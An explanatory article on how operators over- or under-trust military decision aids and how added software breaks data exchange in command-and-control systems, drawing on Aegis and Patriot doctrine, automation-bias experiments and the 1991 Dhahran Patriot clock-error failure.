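# Automation Bias and Interoperability Failures in Command-and-Control Systems That Add New Software

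## What a command-and-control system does and where added software enters it

A command-and-control system consists of the people, procedures, sensors, networks and software through which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces. A warship has one in its combat information centre, and an air-defence battery has one in its control van. The systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry decisions to nuclear forces are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Armed forces usually add to a command-and-control system over decades, installing a better radar, another radio network, or a program that sorts contacts and proposes targets. Many of the additions are decision aids, software that classifies, warns, recommends or summarises for the person who decides.

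When new software is added to a command-and-control system, operators may rely on it more or less than they should, and the software may exchange data badly with the system's older parts. Both problems are easier to follow with an understanding of how the system normally works. Air defence is a good example because the path from sensor to weapon is short and much of the doctrine is public.

### One aircraft, from echo to order

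*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020), a survey from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that advises the US Navy, divides a warship's combat system into parts that detect targets, parts that control (identify the target and decide whether to engage it) and parts that engage. Suppose an aircraft takes off from a coastal airfield and heads towards such a ship, and nobody on the ship knows what it is.

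The ship's radar receives echoes from aircraft, waves, rain and land, and software picks out the likely aircraft. An operator whose console shows the raw returns can examine an unclear echo and judge whether it is an aircraft. A console that shows only processed symbols gives the operator no sign of the echoes the software discarded.

A track is the system's running record of one detected object, with a number, position, course and identity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US joint doctrine for air defence, describes it as "a digital representation of an object" that exists only once a machine process or a human operator has evaluated the detections. (A newer edition came out in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.) As new echoes arrive, software works out which belong to the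 track and recalculates the object's speed and heading. Bath describes a compromise in that calculation. If the software gives new measurements little weight, the track is smooth and supports long predictions, but it lags when the aircraft turns. If it gives them more weight, the track follows the turn but jitters. Most combat systems therefore filter the same measurements differently for different jobs. The height and speed on the screen are estimates, though an operator who watches them for half a minute can usually tell whether the aircraft is climbing or descending.

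A second ship and an early-warning aircraft may detect the same contact and report it over a data link, a radio network such as Link 16 on which units share tracks and orders. Track correlation means deciding whether reports from different sensors concern the same object. In an example from Air & Space Forces Magazine, an operator can treat three tracks that are close together as one entity or as three aircraft, and the choice can change how many weapons the defence sets aside. When software makes the choice and merges the tracks, the operator sees one symbol with one number and cannot see any disagreement among the sensors. A voice call to the other ship, asking what it has detected at that position, can reveal the disagreement.

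Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment helps establish whose aircraft it is by querying the aircraft by radio and reading its coded reply. A valid military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, since transponders break and crews switch them off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish positive identification, which uses physical evidence such as an IFF reply or a visual sighting, from procedural identification, which uses behaviour and counts an aircraft as friendly if it keeps to the agreed corridor, height and time.

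Software can apply such tests through what naval engineers call doctrine, a stored set of rules that determines how the combat system responds to sensor information. The Joint Chiefs accept that automatic identification saves work when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or protection for an enemy. They also describe a rule, which they call "guilt by association", that copies one aircraft's identity to others flying with it. Operators have more information to check for themselves at this stage than at any other, including the aircraft's height, speed, route and radar emissions. They can also consult an airline timetable or, if time allows, hail the aircraft by radio.

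Threat ranking orders tracks by urgency, based on their identity and movement. A typical program gives each track *i* a threat value V<sub>i</sub>, estimates the chance q<sub>i</sub> that the object survives the weapons sent against it, and allocates weapons to minimize the sum of V<sub>i</sub> × q<sub>i</sub>. For example, suppose two tracks have values of 0.9 and 0.3, and the one available interceptor succeeds seven times in ten. Firing at the first track leaves a total of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.57, while firing at the second leaves 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.99, so the program recommends firing at the first. It would make the same recommendation if that track were an airliner with the wrong label. The operator sees a ranked list, perhaps with a proposed weapon, and can question the label of the top track, but the weights used in the ranking were set long before the watch began.

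Settings also affect what the display shows. Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence combat system, has a drop-track doctrine that removes tracks from the operator's screen when they fit preset criteria for false tracks, such as weather clutter (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). This usually helps the operator, but nobody can cross-check a track that is not on the screen. That is one reason to favour a rule from civil aviation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, states that an automated system should keep its users informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output.

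The Joint Chiefs divide the human decision into the authority to assign an identity, the authority to commit (to have a unit prepare, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept) and the authority to engage. Who may give the order also varies. Under centralised control, a battery must ask a higher echelon before it fires at any track. Under decentralised control, the higher echelon monitors and steps in only in exceptional cases. A battery that has lost all communications acts alone under its existing rules. By the time of the decision, nearly everything the commander knows about the aircraft has come through software. All the commander can still do unaided is consider whether the information makes sense as a whole and whether waiting another minute would do much harm.

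### Informing, recommending, acting

Software can enter this chain at any point. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides the naval version into distinct functions and matches AI methods to them. In an earlier, coarser division, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted what a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. They added that automation changes what people do and can require new coordination from them, so an aid does not always reduce an operator's work.

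How much the software does on its own matters as much as where it enters the system. An aid may inform, recommend, or act unless somebody vetoes it. Aegis and the US Army's Patriot air-defence system offer all three, and Kahn and colleagues compare their modes. Both systems also have a manual mode, in which the operator assigns each identity.

| Degree | Aegis | Patriot | What is left to the operator |
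|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Identification doctrine labels a track friend, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification mode does the same | Judging the label and choosing what to do |
| Recommends | Auto SM doctrine picks out threatening targets and notifies the operator | Semiautomatic engagement mode picks out and ranks targets | Ordering the engagement |
| Acts unless vetoed | Auto-Special doctrine fires on threats that meet set parameters | Automatic engagement mode does the same | Halting the engagement in time |

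The lower two rows differ in what happens if the operator does nothing, since an aid that acts unless vetoed will launch a missile and one that only recommends will not. In practice the gap can narrow, because an operator who approves every recommendation within seconds has left the decision to the machine. The degree of automation can also differ from link to link. A crew may fire by hand at a target that an automatic rule identified, in which case "manual" describes only the last link.

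### Why new software lands on old systems

A legacy system is an older system still in service that has new functions added to it. Cost is the most obvious reason there are so many. Bath describes ship combat systems as major investments that evolve through successive "baselines", each chosen to provide the most capability for an affordable sum. Aegis, for example, was moving from Baseline 9 to Baseline 10, which added a new radar and the functions to exploit it. He notes that US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships had long relied on older sensors, some designed in the 1960s and periodically modernised. Patriot's development also began in the 1960s, as a weapon against aircraft. By 2003 it had gained the ability to intercept missiles, and its automation had grown with its tasks, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

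*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes the usual way armed forces buy software as a waterfall, in which requirements come first, followed by design, coding, testing and fielding. Operators try the product near the end, when changing its basic design has become slow and expensive. An army psychologist told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so prone to error that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the interface and fielded it anyway. Established contractors and procurement officials also have reasons to keep the sequence.

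The newest additions are AI aids such as the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with data from many sources to help US forces identify targets, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe in *What is Human in Judgment?* These aids join the same chain and work within its existing arrangements. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. This is true of things an operator cannot change during a watch, such as which evidence the screen shows, but it is perhaps too strong as a general claim, since crews can retrain and commanders can forbid a mode.

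### Too much reliance, and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking other information. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes discounting information that contradicts the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts a case as automation bias only when such information is present. By this definition, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. The paper also excludes operators whose workload gave them no reasonable chance to check. A bad outcome after an operator followed an aid therefore does not by itself establish bias. A reader of an accident report also needs to know how accurate the aid usually was and what else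 the operator could have looked at.

The same philosophers distinguish a weak and a strong form of the bias. Suppose the aid labels the approaching aircraft hostile, but another page of the console shows a civilian IFF reply. In the weak form, the operator never opens that page, while in the strong form, the operator reads the reply and still accepts the aid's label. Showing the contrary evidence prominently should help with the weak form but may do little for the strong one.

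Either form can lead to one of two errors. A crew makes a commission error when it acts on wrong advice from an aid, such as firing because a label wrongly reads "hostile". An omission error occurs when the crew fails to act because the aid gave no alert, such as waiting for an alarm while a real attacker approaches.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works. It concerns attention over hours, and it can continue for years without causing an error if the system never fails. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people give less attention to channels a machine handles. Jovchevski and colleagues consider weak automation bias closely related to complacency. The terms are still worth keeping apart because complacency is a habit in how people monitor a system, while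 automation bias is a way of reaching a decision.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an aid's advice when following it would have been better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example. They point out that automation bias and algorithm aversion are not ends of a single scale. An operator cannot show both towards the same aid at once, but may show neither. Training that only lowers trust could therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

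### Exchange, meaning and procedure

Interoperability is the ability of separate systems and units to exchange data and use them with the same meaning. It can fail at three levels:

- Technical exchange: a ship's track never reaches the battery ashore because the link dropped the message.
- Shared meaning: the track arrives, but the receiving console has no symbol for the sender's identity category and shows another.
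- Shared procedure: both units see a hostile track, and one crew takes an order to commit as permission to fire.

The last two are harder to notice because the equipment shows no fault. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that units on a data link may not all see the same identity information, partly because Link 16 and the older Link 11 use different families of messages, and they advise planners to consider using fewer identity categories to reduce discrepancies. Units from different periods, Bath observes, also have different rules for numbering and identifying tracks, and the networks between them add delays, biases and gaps. Engineers from the US services therefore score an air picture for "commonality", which means that every participant should hold the same track with the same number, position and identity, a standard that a ship can fail even if its own picture is accurate.

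### Coupling and complexity

A system is tightly coupled when a problem in one part spreads quickly to the others, leaving little chance to stop it. It is complex when its parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see.

Air defence tends to be both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and normal accidents theory holds that such systems will have accidents however well people run them. An added software aid may tighten the coupling by shortening the time between a wrong label and a launch. It may also add complexity by drawing on a track that three other functions use, so that an error in the track appears on a second screen and the operator mistakes it for independent confirmation.

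Ding argues that software fails when it does not serve the people who have to use it, even if it meets every requirement. Engineers usually apply a narrower standard and call software a failure only when the code does not meet its requirements. By that standard, neither the ranking program that put a mislabelled airliner at the top of its list nor the link that delivered the label failed. Ding's standard fits the cases better, but anyone about to approve an upgrade still faces the harder question of when an added function that works as specified makes the larger system less safe.

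## Why operators trust a decision aid too much or too little

A new function that works as specified can still make a system less safe if it changes how the crew use the rest of the console. Psychologists have studied that change since the 1990s, at first with students and airline pilots. Their early experiments found people following a machine even when their own instruments clearly contradicted it. More recent work with cadets and soldiers has found less of this, and one large experiment found soldiers who preferred a human analyst's information to a machine's. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things.

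### How an aid's answer replaces the search for evidence

Once software puts a label beside the track of the unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship, the operator has less reason to check its height, speed and radio replies. The operator usually has other work waiting, so they look at the label instead of the data. Designers intend some of this. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI lets users hand technical detail to the system and keep their time for larger choices. But an operator who has stopped looking at the height readings will not notice when they don't match the label.

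Operators become complacent about an aid sooner when they have other tasks to do. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator whose only task is to check one aid will probably check it well, but few people in a combat information centre are in that position.

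The operator then starts to rely on the label instead of investigating. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early research, described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). The operator still reaches a conclusion, and may feel that some thought went into it, but has not searched for evidence.

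Once an operator has accepted an aid's conclusion, later evidence has to overturn that conclusion instead of helping to form it. Suppose the operator has accepted the label "hostile" and then sees that the aircraft is climbing. The operator can doubt the label, or can assume that the height reading is wrong or that the pilot is manoeuvring before an attack. Keeping the label is easier than reassessing the aircraft from scratch. It can also be reasonable, since sensors do err and the aid may use data that the operator lacks.

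*Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports several reasons Skitka gave for why people trust a decision aid too much. People prefer the course that takes the least mental effort. They also work less hard in a group than alone, and they seem to treat a computer as a member of the group, so they feel less responsible for a job they share with it. Some defer to it as an authority that knows more than they do. The article adds that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the machine. An operator who has just come on watch, or has spent the last five minutes on another track, is in much the same position.

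Checking also takes effort. An operator can check a gauge at a glance, but to check a hostile label he or she may have to open two more pages, consult an airline timetable and call another ship, while an aircraft flying at 450 knots comes seven and a half nautical miles closer every minute. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the published experiments and found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically when they were diagnosing a problem and the aid's answer was hard to verify. This went against the usual view that the bias comes from doing several tasks at once. They suggested that the common factor is cognitive load, which can come from one difficult task as well as from several easy ones.

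An earlier review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) likewise listed workload, task complexity and time constraints among the conditions that affect automation bias. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed the number of bias errors. Lyell and Coiera also found that few studies had tested statistically whether people made more errors with an aid than without it. Workload probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

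### The founding experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in an experiment they published in 1999, in which 80 students used a simple flight simulation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. Each student completed eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

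Of the 100 events in the trials, the aid gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events without alerts, while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3%) of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although checking an instrument they knew to be accurate would have exposed the mistake. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

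Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses over the other group on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and lost about six on the 12 that it got wrong. If people kept relying on the aid as much, its advantage would disappear once it failed on roughly one event in five. But this calculation counts every event equally, and in air defence, mislabelling a routine contact is less serious than firing a missile at an airliner. An aid can therefore raise a crew's average score while causing the few errors that matter most.

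The students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overestimating its accuracy cannot explain their over-reliance on it. Students followed more wrong instructions if they believed that the aid made their responses more accurate (correlation 0.59) or that it relieved them of responsibility for watching the gauges and map (0.66). Someone can therefore underrate an aid and still rely on it too much, and asking a crew how much they trust a system may reveal little about whether they check it.

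Airline pilots did no better in a related simulation than students with a joystick, who have little experience and nothing to lose. According to Aviation Today, the researchers programmed the warning display to show a false engine-fire warning, having reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

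Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce these errors. In a further experiment by Skitka's group, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with the co-pilot sharing responsibility for monitoring. The pairs followed about as many wrong instructions as the students working alone, and overlooked about as many events that the aid did not flag. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction made no difference either. A briefing on automation bias cut the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unflagged events they overlooked.

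### Why people miss the failures of a consistently accurate aid

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers track a target, manage fuel and supervise an automated engine monitor at the same time. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. The first group missed far more of the monitor's failures. When other volunteers had only the monitor to watch, they detected its failures efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

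Later work supports the finding. Lyell and Coiera, as quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, reported that people made significantly more bias errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This result is known as a paradox because a better aid leaves people less able to cope when it fails.

Operators gradually stop checking a reliable aid because they learn from experience that the checks turn up nothing. Suppose each check takes 20 seconds. If the aid is wrong once in 20 answers, an operator who checks every answer finds about one error per seven minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in 1,000, finding an error takes more than five and a half hours of checking. On most days, operators using the more reliable aid are right to spend that time on something else.

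The finding concerns what people do when an aid fails, and it doesn't justify building worse aids. An aid that rarely fails may still leave fewer errors in total, as it did for Skitka's students. People stayed alert because the aid's accuracy varied, not simply because it was lower. The practical problem is with aids whose accuracy depends on conditions. If an identification program has been right through years of peacetime patrols, its first hard case may come in a crisis, when the crew have never seen it fail.

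### Knowledge of AI and the willingness to switch

The early experiments used cockpit warnings and student volunteers, so they did not show whether people would treat AI advice on a military task the same way. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this question in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were nationally representative, except those from Russia and China, which represented only city dwellers.

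Respondents had to judge from the shape of an aircraft in a picture whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In a control condition, they received no recommendation and their first answer stood. In the other conditions, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation was correct.

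Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to strike a balance. Their prediction drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. As predicted, the estimated chance that a respondent would switch answers after AI advice rose from 20% at the lowest level of AI background to 25% at the peak, then fell to 16% at the highest level. For familiarity with AI alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

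These percentages cover every trial with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the respondent's first answer. Since the advice was correct about half the time, it would have contradicted the first answer in about half the trials. If people switched only when contradicted, they did so in roughly 40%, 50% and 32% of disagreements at the three points on the curve, which is a lot of deference to advice no better than chance.

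However, respondents did not know that the advice was so poor, and many had little knowledge of their own to judge it by. In the practice rounds they correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, or 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow an algorithm that has "undergone extensive testing and training". The curve also counts every switch, whether from a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, so it measures willingness to follow advice, of which automation bias is only a part. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, as only 25 in the whole sample answered both questions on AI knowledge fully correctly.

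Another result supports the claim that knowledge improves judgement as well as reducing switching. Among respondents with low practice scores, the share of switches in the right direction rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Respondents whose trust in AI was above the median followed the algorithm substantially more often when it had been thoroughly tested, while those below the median paid little attention to testing. If that pattern holds for crews, a test report will do little to persuade an operator who already distrusts AI.

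### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who go on to become army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Their main test covered only AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where a careful look at the picture was enough to confirm the right answer.

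The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion. A regression in the same paper, however, gives rates of automation bias about twice as high.

| Measure | Cadets | Public | Trials counted |
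|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All easier trials with AI advice, correct or wrong |
| Followed wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only those with wrong AI advice |
| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | All easier trials with AI advice, correct or wrong |

The lower figures differ from the regression's estimates because they use a different denominator. They represent 20 of 516 trials for cadets and 143 of 1,592 for the public, and those totals are close to the number of easier trials in which respondents received any AI advice. Including the half of trials with correct advice lowers the rate, because respondents had no wrong advice to follow in them. The regression kept only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background. Its estimates of 8% for cadets (confidence interval 4.4%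 to 12.1%) and 18% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%) are therefore the better measure of how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. The cadets' rate is a little under half the public's by either method, and the regression's confidence intervals do not overlap.

The aversion figures have a more serious problem. If the advice was correct in about half the trials, then an aversion rate of 44% or 45% of all trials means that people distrusted correct advice nearly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes everyone who did not switch answers, even those whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that their measure cannot separate distrust of the aid from confidence in one's first answer.

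In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%. Suppose, for illustration, that their first answers in the main trials were as accurate as in practice. In every 100 trials with correct advice, the cadets would have started with a wrong answer in 23, and they switched to the right one in about 11. The public would have started with a wrong answer in 48, and they switched in about 10. The cadets would then have accepted nearly half the corrections they needed and the public about a fifth, a large difference in aversion despite almost identical overall switching rates. First answers were probably less accurate than this, because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features, but the calculation still shows why the reported equality in aversion is weak evidence.

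The cadets' greater skill may also explain their lower rate of bias, since people who can see the right answer need advice less. The regression is evidence against skill being the whole explanation, because the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, which had no significant effect of their own. However, five practice rounds are a coarse measure of skill, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

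The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, and chatbots spread in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. The first point holds for the identification task, but the experiment also measures how people regard advice from an algorithm, and that could have changed. They acknowledge that some of the cadets' higher AI background came from exposure since 2022. On Horowitz and Kahn's curve, three more years of exposure might have moved the public's rate in either direction, and only a new public survey could show which.

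The comparison also cannot show why the cadets did better. Every cadet had trained at West Point, so there was no untrained group to compare them with, and they differed from the public in nationality, sex ratio and choice of career. Defense One (2026) wrote that the academy's efforts on AI "seemed to work", which is a stronger claim than the study's design supports. The best evidence of good calibration is that the cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public made almost no distinction.

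The experiment also differed from work at a console in ways that probably made bias less likely. Respondents gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator may see an automatic label before forming a view. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, and the advice was wrong about as often as it was right, so they could not grow used to an aid that never fails. Omission errors could not occur, because respondents had no chance to revise an answer unless advice arrived. The West Point results are therefore of little use for warning systems, where the danger may be that an alarm fails to sound.

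### Soldiers who preferred a human analyst

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested conditions closer to an officer's decision to kill than an aircraft quiz for cadets. They built a replica of an AI decision aid that a military had used for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

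In one study, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision aid, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed this difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for assuming that commanders will approve a machine's proposals without scrutiny. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

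The result is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to machines. It is less clear evidence of algorithm aversion, because approval rates alone cannot establish that a rejected strike should have gone ahead. Participants who wanted stronger reasons before accepting heavy civilian losses may have been prudent.

The kind of decision may also matter. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. An officer who declines to strike a building can usually strike it later, but a crew that declines to fire on an aircraft closing on their ship could lose the ship, so ignoring the aid is less clearly the cautious choice. The Israeli finding may therefore hold for deliberate targeting but not for air defence, where delays of seconds matter and the aid recommends self-protection.

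The Israeli team reported that features explaining the aid's output made people more thoughtful about its recommendations and less averse to them. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that pushed users to question the output and verify it independently worked best against automation bias. An explanation can thus make an operator more willing to follow the aid whether or not it is right. Testing for this effect requires cases in which the experimenter knows the correct answer.

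## How a new software function breaks the exchange between systems

To check an aid's label, an operator needs other evidence, such as another ship's track or an IFF reply. That evidence usually reaches the console through the same networks and software that feed the aid. If a new function disrupts the exchange of data, the label may be wrong and the evidence needed to check it may also be wrong or missing.

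The exchange between systems can fail even when every part meets its specification, because the specifications can rest on different assumptions. Each specification describes one part and relies on assumptions about the parts connected to it, such as what time their clocks show, what unit a number is in, or how long they will run between restarts.

### What goes in and what the operator sees

The table gives an invented example of seven such mismatches.

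| Mismatch | What goes in | What comes out | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks or coordinates | Two accurate positions for one aircraft, one with the wrong time on it | Positions too far apart to match | Two aircraft |
| Units or meaning | A height of 3,000, in metres | A height of 3,000, in feet | An aircraft at less than a third of its real height |
| Track numbers | A question about a number that now belongs to another aircraft | Correct data on the wrong aircraft | A believable height and course |
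| Software versions | A correction from "hostile" to "friend" in a format that only the newer version reads | Nothing, because the older version discards it | The old label, "hostile" |
| Lost or stale messages | A position report that arrives 30 seconds late | An old position plotted as current, or no position | An aircraft where it no longer is, or empty sky |
| Modes | A switch from manual to automatic identification at another console | Labels from a rule instead of a colleague | The same labels as before |
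| Reused code | A target faster than the original designers expected | A calculation outside the range in which it works | A normal screen with the target missing or misplaced |

Any of these failures can occur without an error message. A crew that believes the screen when no other information contradicts it may not be showing automation bias in the strict sense.

Several of these failures occurred in four joint exercises that the US armed forces held in 1996 and 1997. Military testers recorded 43 "significant interoperability problems" in 15 systems, according to *Joint Military Operations* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Patriot had eight and Aegis seven, the most of any systems. In one exercise, a system identified a friendly aircraft as hostile and did not accept the correction, and the players "shot down" a commercial airliner. Engineers had modified that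 system without submitting it for a new interoperability test. In other cases, duplicate tracks distorted the shared picture, and excess messages crashed systems at critical moments. GAO attributed most of the 43 problems to software faults specific to one system, so ordinary bugs can cause these failures as well as mismatched assumptions. Such a bug may stay hidden until another system sends the data that trigger it.

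Track numbers cause trouble partly because crews say them aloud. If the system has reassigned a number to another aircraft, an officer who asks what that track is doing will get a prompt, accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. This may have misled the crew of the USS Vincennes in 1988. A voice call is normally a good check on a screen, but here it repeats the error because it relies on the same number.

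### One aircraft shown as two

Suppose two ships track the same aircraft, which is flying at 250 metres per second, and the second ship's clock is two seconds slow. At exactly noon the second ship measures the aircraft's position correctly but stamps the report 11:59:58. The first ship's software reads the stamp, treats the position as two seconds old, and moves it forward along the aircraft's course to bring it up to date:

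2 s × 250 m/s = 500 m

The first ship's own radar shows the aircraft at its true position. If the track correlation rule treats reports more than 400 m apart as different objects, the screen shows two aircraft on the same course, 500 m apart. Both radars are accurate and the rule works as designed. The ranking program may then set aside weapons for two targets. If the IFF reply attaches to only one of the tracks, the operator sees a friendly aircraft with an unidentified one just ahead of it.

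A trial with slow aircraft would miss the fault, because at 150 m/s the same clock error moves the report only 300 m and the software correctly shows one aircraft. Raising the matching limit to 600 m would hide the fault at 250 m/s, but it would also merge two real aircraft flying 500 m apart. Coordinate errors affect tracks differently from clock errors, which move each track along its own course and move fast aircraft furthest. If the second ship's navigation system places the ship 500 m too far north, all its tracks move 500 m north whatever their speed.

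### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no Patriot missile was launched to intercept it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot system failed to respond because two clock readings did not match, as in the example of the two ships, but here both readings came from the same computer.

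GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that the Patriot system's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2, and to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. In the Gulf War, crews instead used it to defend fixed sites against missiles flying at about Mach 5, with a computer based on a 1970s design. Alpha Battery, which protected Dhahran Air Base, had been running for more than 100 hours.

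When a Patriot radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the software predicts where the object should appear next from its velocity and the time since the last detection. GAO calls the predicted area the range gate. If the radar finds the object there, the system confirms it as a Scud and continues tracking. The software ignores anything outside the gate.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary notation has no exact form for 0.1, just as decimal notation has none for one third, so the computer used a number that was slightly too small. Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), calculated that it fell short by one part in 2<sup>20</sup>, or roughly one in a million. Over 100 hours this gives:

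- Error per tick: 0.1 × 2<sup>−20</sup> ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Total error: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO worked out how far the range gate would move as the error grew.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

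Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. By 100 hours the shift was five times as large. GAO's distances imply a target speed of 2,000 m/s, but elsewhere GAO gives the speed as Mach 5, or about 1,680 m/s. At that speed the gate would have shifted about 575 m by 100 hours, and the missile would still have been well outside it.

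Skeel noticed that this arithmetic does not fully explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both clock readings are short by the same amount, the error cancels when the software subtracts one from the other. For two pulses one second apart, at 360,000 and 360,001 seconds, the old conversion gives 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567, which still differ by one second to within a millionth of a second.

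According to Skeel, a software update had broken this cancellation. Programmers adapting Patriot to fast missiles added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The software could then subtract an old, inaccurate reading from a new, accurate one:

360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds

The software looked for the Scud where it would have been a third of a second later. The new routine was better than the old one, but the system would have tracked more accurately if the programmers had used the new routine throughout the software or not at all.

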